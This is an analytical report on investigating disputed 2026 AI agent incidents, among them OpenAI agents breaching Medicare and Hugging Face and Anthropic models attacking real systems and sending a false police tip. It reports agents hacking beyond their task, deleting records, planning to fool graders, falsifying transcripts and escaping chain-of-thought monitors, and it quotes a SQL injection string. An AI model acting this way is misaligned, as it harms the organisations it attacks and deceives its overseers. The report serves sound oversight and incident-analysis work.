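# Investigating and certifying AI safety incidents when accounts conflict

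## What must be established after a disputed AI incident

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI system that the American company OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the system to research medical spending. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and described the breach as accidental and "not super sophisticated". The company maintained that the system had reached no personal health records or other sensitive data, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Jo Briskey, the MP chairing the inquiry, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Neither side disputed the break-in. The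 open questions were how serious it was, whether it broke Australian law, and how anyone outside OpenAI could check the company's description of it.

Broadly, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, took unauthorised action, or came close to doing either. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Some definitions are narrower. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a public monitor of such events, reserves "incident" for events that lead to harm and uses "hazard" for those that plausibly could. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on this distinction. The developer is the company that built the AI system, and the affected party is whoever owns the systems, data or interests that the AI system touched. Each usually gives an account of what happened, why, and how serious it was.

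AI safety incidents became regular news in 2026. In July, a large group of OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar conduct in its own tests of advanced models.

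### What an agent leaves behind

The systems in these cases were agents, which Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* defines as models connected to tools and designed to act across many steps by themselves. The model receives an instruction, writes out some reasoning, and issues a command to a tool such as a browser or a command line. Surrounding software, called scaffolding, runs the command and returns the result, and the model reasons again. The runs in which Claude attacked real systems each repeated this loop for roughly 10 to 34 hours, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

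A transcript records one such run: the instructions, the reasoning, the actions and the results. The reasoning text is called the chain of thought, and investigators read it as evidence of what the system was trying to do. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot in 2025, shows why they want this evidence. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot give away private data. Ezell and colleagues could trace the route of the attack from the public advisories, but they could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for its user's wishes or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. A repair for one of these failures may not fix the other.

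Transcripts do not show how a model was trained, so an investigator who suspects the training also needs system documentation and change logs, which list what the developer altered between versions. Transcripts may also have been deleted or never stored. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. Even a complete chain of thought is imperfect evidence, because the written reasoning does not always match the process that produces the model's actions. Words such as "aim" and "belief" are shorthand here for patterns in what a system writes and does, and Ezell and colleagues also use such terms without assuming a human-like mind.

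### Eight questions in place of one

"What happened?" covers at least eight separate questions:

1. Did the event occur?
2. Which system did it, and who was running that system? (This is attribution.)
3. How large was it?
4. What was the system aiming at?
5. What caused it?
6. How much harm did it do?
7. When did each party know?
8. Who was responsible?

People sometimes dispute whether an incident occurred at all. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that, after AISI's disclosure, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise the power of the developers' new tools. Evidence from a second party helps counter that suspicion. In the Medicare case, Services Australia, the agency responsible for the scheme, confirmed five days after OpenAI's email that the portal had a vulnerability, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This made the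 story credible but did not by itself establish that an OpenAI agent had exploited the vulnerability, which the agency had learned from OpenAI. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

Attribution is therefore easy for whoever ran the agent and hard for everyone else. AISI ran its own tests, so it could report that an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had taken most of the unsanctioned actions and that one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken a couple. A website owner sees incoming requests but may be unable to trace them to a model, let alone to a particular run.

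Any estimate of an incident's size depends on how thoroughly someone has searched. The public learned only in September, from Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since May, nearly two months before the attack that made headlines. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while assembling material for outside researchers. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, filtered them for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the remaining 9.2 million. It found nothing else of similar or worse severity. The second search is much better evidence than the first, but it still relies on a filter and on a Claude model's reading of what other Claude models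 did.

Accounts have proved least stable on the question of what the system was aiming at. In its statement of 30 July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real organisations because it falsely believed they were part of the exercise. The company's prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and Claude's chain of thought repeatedly referred to a simulation. On 9 September the company withdrew this explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. In the meantime, its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the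 same tool results without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now attributes the conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness. The same testing mistake led to the same kind of outcome with a second model, Opus 4.7, but that model's aims were different, since it had known all along that its target was a real company and had assumed that the company was fair game.

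Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into system factors (training and design), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent meets) and cognitive errors (failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly). These form a chain, with the cognitive error closest to the event. A root cause is a condition in training, instructions, containment or management without which the incident would not have happened, and an incident can have more than one. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, which makes the open connection a root cause. But the company also holds that Claude should behave properly when containment fails, and it looked in the training for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning without finding a single source. An account that names only the open connection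 is therefore accurate but incomplete.

Naming a cause can also easily become a judgment about who was responsible. Anthropic's July text attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding "between us and our evaluation partner". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), reporting on the same text, said the hacks happened because the partner, a company named Irregular, had provided internet access through a misunderstanding. The two accounts describe the same mistake, but a reader of the original would blame both firms and a reader of the newspaper only the contractor.

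Claims about harm can also shift as they are repeated. In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI wrote that its review had found "no evidence" of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. By the time of the hearing, the press was reporting the company's position as a flat denial that the agent had accessed sensitive data. The email also disclosed that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server. Whether it is fair to call this "non-sensitive" depends on whether the concern is patient privacy or the portal's security.

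Investigators must establish what each party knew and when, because a single figure for the delay hides who caused it. In the Medicare case, dates in documents tabled in the Australian parliament show that OpenAI caused most of the delay and the Australian government caused some of it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia four weeks later, on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

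Two accounts can agree on several of these questions and disagree on others. Anthropic and the Philadelphia police agree that a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder and that it went no further than a spam filter, but the company wrote of "minimal real-world impact" while the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (The Pulse of NH, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). In a test in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and invented identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI and Anthropic agree on those events, but their results give readers different ideas of how widespread the problem is. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83 per cent of the time and three other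 models did so between 0 and 13 per cent of the time, which suggests a fault peculiar to one model. AISI reported that other models had also carried out unauthorised attacks of this type in simulated tests (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The results are compatible because the tests differed.

### Reporting, investigating, certifying and blaming

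Reporting an incident means telling somebody that it occurred. Investigating it means gathering the records and testing explanations against them. Certifying a finding means that a named body formally states that it meets a specified standard of proof. Assigning blame means judging that some party failed in a duty, which may carry penalties.

Reports are most useful early, but investigations take time. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI delayed notifying Australia because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and he now thinks that was a mistake. Anthropic went public quickly in July and later withdrew a claim about Claude's beliefs that it blamed on its haste. An early report avoids both errors if it covers only the event, the targets and the dates, and leaves claims about aims for later.

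A report also does not guarantee that anyone will investigate. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in its incident monitor, with an AI-generated summary and a warning not to treat it as the OECD's official view. The monitor draws on news articles and holds no transcripts, so it is useful for counting incidents but can hardly be used to establish what caused one. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that OpenAI notified the European authorities of the Hugging Face attack, but that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent outside investigation.

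Assigning blame can hinder an investigation, because people who expect punishment have reason to say less. This is presumably why GovAI, which wants mandatory reporting to cover more incidents, also proposes trials of "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage candid and early reports. A parliamentary committee is well placed to question an executive in public and to judge whether a company treated a country decently, but not to search the roughly 50 petabytes of data that OpenAI is now reviewing. A developer may be the best investigator available but a poor certifier, since its signature adds nothing for a reader who already doubts its account.

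### The four kinds of body

| Body | Records | Powers | Expertise | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Transcripts, training records, change logs | Full control of its own systems; can rerun the model | The model's training and behaviour | Reputation, sales, legal exposure |
| Affected party | Its own server logs, files and messages | Can inspect its own systems, complain or sue | Its own systems and losses | Redress; avoiding blame for weak defences |
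| Government | What others report, or what the law lets it demand | From voluntary agreements to compulsory powers | Law and security; AI testing in a few institutes | Public safety, political standing, investment |
| Independent researcher | What the developer agrees to show | None beyond its agreement; can publish | Model behaviour and testing | Credibility; continued access |

The developer has a large advantage in records, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it may not apply the best methods of causal analysis and that it has poor incentives to share some of its findings. Its tools can also fail. When Anthropic tried out new monitors that read the chain of thought, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Still, a developer's interest in the outcome does not make its account false. Anthropic's own researchers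 produced its September assessment, which was considerably worse for the company than its July statement.

Affected parties know what they lost but little about the agent. They also have an interest in defending their own conduct. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that organisations there should invest more in protecting their websites. This is sensible advice, but it also shifts part of the responsibility onto the victim.

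Government bodies differ in their leverage over developers and in their independence from them. An elected politician may have no more leverage than a journalist. When a member of the US House of Representatives wrote to Anthropic to ask for its logs, the company did not release them, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Representative Casar (2026). AISI has the technical skill but receives its access to models under voluntary agreements with the developers, according to Country News. It can also be a party to the case. The conduct described in its *Incident Report* took place in AISI's own tests, with internet access that it had deliberately provided and some safety filters switched off, so AISI was investigating its own choices as well as the models' behaviour. The Australian government wants investment from the American companies it is examining.

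Independent researchers come closest to having no stake. The most prominent is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models and has signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though developers give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In a separate METR study of how fast Anthropic's research is moving, the company's redactions before publication limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. METR cannot compel the companies it examines to hand over transcripts, so it depends on their consent for evidence.

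## How accounts of recent incidents have differed

Most public disagreements about AI incidents in 2025 and 2026 arose because one party described the harm while the other judged the conduct, or because one party spoke before the evidence was complete. Fewer were outright contradictions, in which two parties make claims about the same thing that cannot both be true. The distinction matters because more evidence can settle a contradiction about a date, but it may do little to settle whether a false report that nobody read was serious.

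### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website that collects information about unsolved killings. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page had not described any suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank. The Pulse of NH reported that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms.

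Nobody disputes these facts. Anderson (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. The police then searched the website's records, found the submission and confirmed that it had gone to spam. This is good corroboration of Anthropic's account, because the company could hardly have described an unread message on somebody else's website unless its model had sent it.

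Anthropic and the police disagreed about how much the tip mattered. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, gave a rating of "minimal real-world impact" to a whole group of incidents, including the tip. The company considered these incidents much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. The police acknowledged that their safeguards had limited the impact, but wrote that this did not "diminish the seriousness" of an AI system posing as somebody who knew something about a killing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*.

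The police's own records support Anthropic's description of the impact as minimal, because the website's spam filter caught the tip before it reached an investigator. Anthropic's controls had not stopped the model, and officials did not explain why the filter caught the message. Anthropic was describing what happened, while the police were also concerned with what could have happened if a detective had spent a week looking for the imaginary suspect. Every near miss has minimal impact, so that description does not by itself show that the incident was unimportant.

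The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip, on 28 September, and another nine to notify the police, on 7 October. These figures come from the dates in the police statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The total delay was therefore closer to twelve weeks than to two months, and most of it passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. The AFP story in The Straits Times reported that the police had criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident, which makes a failure of monitoring look like a decision to stay silent.

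Accounts differ slightly on the date of the notice. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese account of the company's report, put it at 8 October, after Anthropic had finished a technical check. The police gave 7 October. The most likely explanation is that the two dates refer to different contacts, since company representatives met police officials on 8 October. Phone or email records would resolve the discrepancy, which matters mainly for establishing how long Anthropic spent checking before it told anyone.

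It is harder to say whether Claude was trying to deceive anybody. Search Engine Journal reported that Anthropic had read the transcript and thought the model seemed to be creating example content, though the company said further analysis might change its view. The police described how the message would have looked to a detective. Both descriptions can be correct, because an invented example becomes a false statement once someone sends it to a real tip line. The distinction could matter in law. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* noted that Pennsylvania generally makes it a misdemeanour for "a person" to knowingly give false reports to law enforcement. Neither "person" nor "knowingly" applies easily to a language model.

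The coverage also introduced a conflict that was not in the parties' own accounts. AFP listed the White House among the organisations "impacted" by Claude's actions. Anthropic had written that some cases involved websites run by government agencies, and that it had briefed the White House about them. AFP appears to have made a mistake, which readers can catch by checking Anthropic's text.

### The breaches in tests built by Irregular

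Anthropic's four more serious incidents raised the question of whether the test or the model was at fault. All four occurred in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built and that were open to the internet by mistake. In these exercises, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag".

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It had found three incidents by the following day, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the organisations affected, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so at that point they had no account to compare with Anthropic's.

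In one of the three incidents, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, which Opus 4.7 attacked in four runs. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic concluded in July that these incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test, and alignment is the extent to which a model behaves as its developer intends. This diagnosis mostly excused the model, which Anthropic said had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic did not blame Irregular. It wrote that neither company had known about the open connection and that both could have found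 it by checking the environment or reading the logs. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and conceded that its prompt had set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

Early reports repeated this explanation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed the models' treatment of real systems to the misunderstanding with the evaluation partner. Virtualization Review (2026) contrasted the incident with the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed environment. That contrast still holds, but it concerns only how the models reached the internet, not what they did once they were there.

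By 31 August, Anthropic's position had shifted. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and also to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. The 9 September assessment kept both parts of this explanation and gave much more evidence for the alignment problems. A month later, the company published a further report on milder conduct.

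| Disclosure | What Anthropic searched | What it reported | Its main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 141,006 evaluation runs | Three incidents | Operational failure; Claude took the internet for a simulation |
| 9 September | About 481 million transcripts | The same three and a fourth | Open connection, with biased reasoning and recklessness |
| 9 October | Tests that use real websites, internal use, training environments | Four categories of lesser actions, including the police tip | Mostly "persistence": working around a restriction instead of stopping |

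Besides withdrawing its claim about what Claude had believed, Anthropic revised a more hopeful finding in September. In July, it had noted that its newest model, the research model, stopped on its own once it realised that its target was real, whereas the older Opus 4.7 had carried on. The company warned against reading much into three cases but wrote that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. Its researchers later restarted the research model from various points in its transcript, and most of the time it continued the attack. Anthropic now says the original stop may have been luck.

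The description of the harm changed as well. The July report stated that the Opus 4.7 runs had extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. The September summary added that the model had deleted records, which is a different kind of harm from reading them.

Anthropic already had the transcripts of these three incidents in July, so the later diagnosis did not depend on new records. The main difference was the methods. Besides rerunning the models, the researchers now examined their internal activity and asked them follow-up questions. Mythos 5, for instance, more readily admitted possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. An outsider who had the full transcripts in July but could not rerun the models might well have made the same mistake as Anthropic.

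The open connection was necessary for the real-world harm, as Anthropic maintains, but the company's later experiments suggest that the choice of model also matters a great deal. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If the setup alone explained the conduct, these rates should have been much closer. As Anthropic acknowledges, the comparison is weakened by the fact that the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

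A misconfiguration also does not easily explain what happened in the UK institute's test, because the institute had enabled internet access on purpose. Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Some coverage missed the change in diagnosis. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described the September findings but said that the environment had lied to the model by accident, "and the model believed it", which is close to the explanation Anthropic had just taken back. The mistake is understandable, since the September text still described the misconfiguration prominently and the sentence The Next Web quoted about it was accurate.

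The two diagnoses contradict each other on whether a sincere mistake about the simulation explained the attacks, especially in the case of Mythos 5. On other points, Anthropic mostly changed its emphasis. It found no sign in either review that the models had pursued goals beyond the assigned task. Both diagnoses came from Anthropic, however, and METR's investigation may lead to a third.

A different problem is how to reconcile the October disclosure with the very large search in September, which found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". Yet the October report described several further incidents. Mythos Preview had exploited a flaw in a university's analysis tool to run commands on its server. An unreleased research model had sent a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Mythos 5 had used access tokens from a local government's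 property map to reach data that the public normally pays for.

The two reports are compatible because they had different scopes. According to ITmedia, Anthropic's review began with cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access, and later expanded to include tests that connect to real websites, internal use and training environments. The September claim was also only about severity. It didn't rule out other incidents, and Claude had sent the Philadelphia tip nearly two months earlier. Anthropic rated the severity itself, and the Philadelphia police might not have rated their case so far below the others.

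### Who probed the Education Department's website?

In the cases above, the developer identified its own models. It is much harder for people who find an agent's traces on the open web to work out whose agent it was. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) attempted this for Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab in San Francisco. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, they reported that on 17 June agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that holds civil rights data about schools.

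One of these requests contained an attempted SQL injection, which is text written so that a database will treat it as part of a command. The agents asked for records where the state number was 1 "OR 1=1". Because 1=1 is always true, a vulnerable database would have returned the records for every state. The attempt failed, and a department spokesperson said the department had observed no impact on its services.

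The researchers worked from the files of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive through which the agents had sent their requests, and did not have the agents' transcripts. The requests matched a question about school counsellors and race-related bullying from DeepSearchQA, a set of web-research problems from Google. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6 per cent of those used the combination of search settings that the question called for.

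On its own, the tag is weak evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, because anyone can add such a tag to a web address and only about one request in twenty had it. The match with DeepSearchQA makes it likely that somebody had given the agents a research task and that they had turned to hacking by themselves. It does not identify a company, since other developers can use the same questions.

News outlets differed widely in how confidently they reported the attribution. The Associated Press headline *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026), published four days before Transluce's report, attributed the probing to OpenAI's models without qualification. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that Transluce did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI".

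Transluce wrote those words about a different incident. On 28 May and 9 June, the same archive captured 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada from agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen carried attacks. Cable and colleagues attached their caveat to these attempts, but noted that the tactics resembled earlier activity they had attributed to OpenAI. Bot Mutiny applied the caveat to both the Canadian and American cases, which made the researchers seem more doubtful about the American case than they had been. The Associated Press headline went beyond what the tags and the benchmark question could prove.

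TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* reasonably described attribution as unconfirmed in both cases, but it also said the agents were searching for "private information". The researchers had written that the agents were seeking publicly available data, and that they had found no instance of the agents accessing anything else. Since TechRadar was summarising the researchers' work, the researchers' version should prevail.

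OpenAI's response did not settle who was responsible for the attempt on the Education Department. According to Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say*, the company acknowledged that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, but said it had found no evidence that they had obtained non-public information. The acknowledgement makes it more plausible that OpenAI's agents also visited the Education Department's website, but it is not an admission that they tried to break in. TechRadar reported that the company was looking into Transluce's findings. OpenAI's logs could probably settle who was responsible, as they did for the Medicare portal.

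An earlier Transluce report handled the same uncertainty by making a narrower claim. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined traffic through a web security service and found three further hacking attempts, against a university library, an American data provider and an Australian government health site. They linked "at least some" of the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* explained that the similarities behind this link concerned the data provider and the Australian site, which leaves open whether the attempt on the university library was linked too. Mint's headline nevertheless attributed the attempts on all three targets to OpenAI.

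### Anthropic's espionage report of November 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack orchestrated predominantly by AI, but some security researchers questioned how much of the work the AI had really done. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and concluded after an investigation that it was "a highly sophisticated espionage campaign", according to Fortune (2025). It labeled the attackers GTG-1002. They were people outside Anthropic using Claude as a tool, whereas in the incidents of 2026 the models exceeded what their own developers had intended.

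Anthropic was in a good position to know that someone had misused its model, because the activity passed through its own systems. The claim that the AI did the work "predominantly" is harder to support. The human operators may have planned the campaign, chosen the targets and used other tools where Anthropic could not see, so its records would tend to show Claude's part more fully than theirs. Anthropic's interests do not settle whether the claim is accurate either, because the announcement embarrassed a company that sells safe AI but also advertised how capable its model was. The sceptics had even less evidence, and without the transcripts they could point out what was missing but could not show that the claim was false.

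## How outside researchers reconstructed the Hugging Face attack

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had reached some of its internal data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not yet know which model powered the agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' transcripts, the kind of evidence that sceptics of Anthropic's espionage report never had. METR published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the same day OpenAI released its own technical report.

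### Six kinds of record

Ezell and colleagues recommend that investigators of an agent incident obtain activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. OpenAI held five of the six kinds of this evidence in the Hugging Face case.

| Record | Holder | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | OpenAI | What each agent received as instructions, did, and got back | Gaps; an agent may alter them |
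| Chains of thought | OpenAI | What an agent wrote about its plans and the limits of its task | The text may not match the process behind the action |
| Messages and files that agents shared | OpenAI, on whose server they sat | How the agents divided the work | Anyone with administrator access could edit them |
| Developer's server logs | OpenAI | Exact times, connections and new accounts | No information about reasons |
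| Affected party's logs | Hugging Face | What the intruder touched and took | Cannot identify the model or count the agents |
| The model itself | OpenAI | Whether it would act the same way in changed conditions | Risky to run; the developer may withdraw it |

The chain of thought is the best evidence of what Ezell and colleagues call cognitive errors, such as a false belief about how a test is graded. Instructions and tool results show contextual factors. System factors come largely from training, so an investigator needs the developer's training records or the ability to rerun the model.

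Evidence from both companies linked the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's agents. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems, but nobody there connected it with Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff found Hugging Face credentials the next day among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Because the two companies had collected this evidence separately, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. This account comes from OpenAI, but Hugging Face had good reason to object if it was false. Instead, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration in the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging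 Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. From 7 July, the company launched tens of thousands of agents on this test, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off so it could measure their full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they could all install software through a shared package server called Artifactory.

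Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible by the intended route. OpenAI gives a lower figure of 22 per cent, based on the 198 of 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could use Artifactory to leave notes for other agents. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

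The agents soon worked out how the test generated its flags, which gave them the right answer to any task. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained without solving the task, so hundreds of them worked for days on ways to fool it. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not set up this check, and that the agents could have had a perfect score just by submitting the flags.

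The attack on Hugging Face began because some agents hoped that records of other test runs stored there would reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. OpenAI counts 14 credentials and METR counts two. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to disclose confidential information. Shortly after 16:00 UTC, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines, and in under 13 hours they had administrative access to several groups of machines. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

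### Six days at OpenAI

Three days after the disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that executives from across the industry were calling for more detail and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists the company was still investigating. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to give access to Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and to Ryan Greenblatt, who was working under contract to METR and belonged to Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

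The agreement set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the nature of the test contributed. OpenAI requested the last question and set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because an agent first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. METR did not check whether any agent had gained the same access before 26 June.

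The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The researchers could study what Ezell and colleagues call contextual factors and cognitive errors, but hardly any system factors.

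OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. The researchers started with about 80 transcripts and part of the message board, and asked for more. They received about 200 more transcripts, but did not get the full copy of the board until late on the final day. OpenAI invited them back on 5 August and again on 15 August, for two days each time. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, all with the original chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the board. The entry count overstates the number of messages and files, because agents had cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. METR reassembled the entries into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and estimated that a few thousand more messages and a few hundred more files remained unidentified.

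The researchers also interviewed nine members of OpenAI's research staff and used about $400,000 in free computing credit. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. OpenAI kept the right to redact non-public information from the researchers' report.

The outside researchers also had no access to the model that ran about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, an unreleased research model that METR calls HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model"). The other 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI told the outside researchers that it had deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible safety measure, but it ruled out the kind of rerun that had changed Anthropic's diagnosis of its own incidents.

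### How much of the activity the researchers saw

For the first two visits, the researchers relied on transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and had an AI agent look for the transcript each message came from. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. The agent found the source transcripts for only three of those 15, and a more careful search by OpenAI found them for six.

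Six out of 15 is 40 per cent, but the sample is so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 16 to 68 per cent. The result was cause for concern, but it was too imprecise to show that the transcripts covered less than half of the attack. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25 per cent of them, which gives an interval of roughly 20 to 30 per cent. The true share is probably a little higher because the search overlooked some matches, but most of the attack was still missing from the transcripts the researchers had seen.

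OpenAI responded by collecting a broader set for the third visit, taking every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the address of the message board. From this larger set, the researchers learned that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was the name of an agent that was handing out work to hundreds of others. They had previously thought it was the name of a stage in a project.

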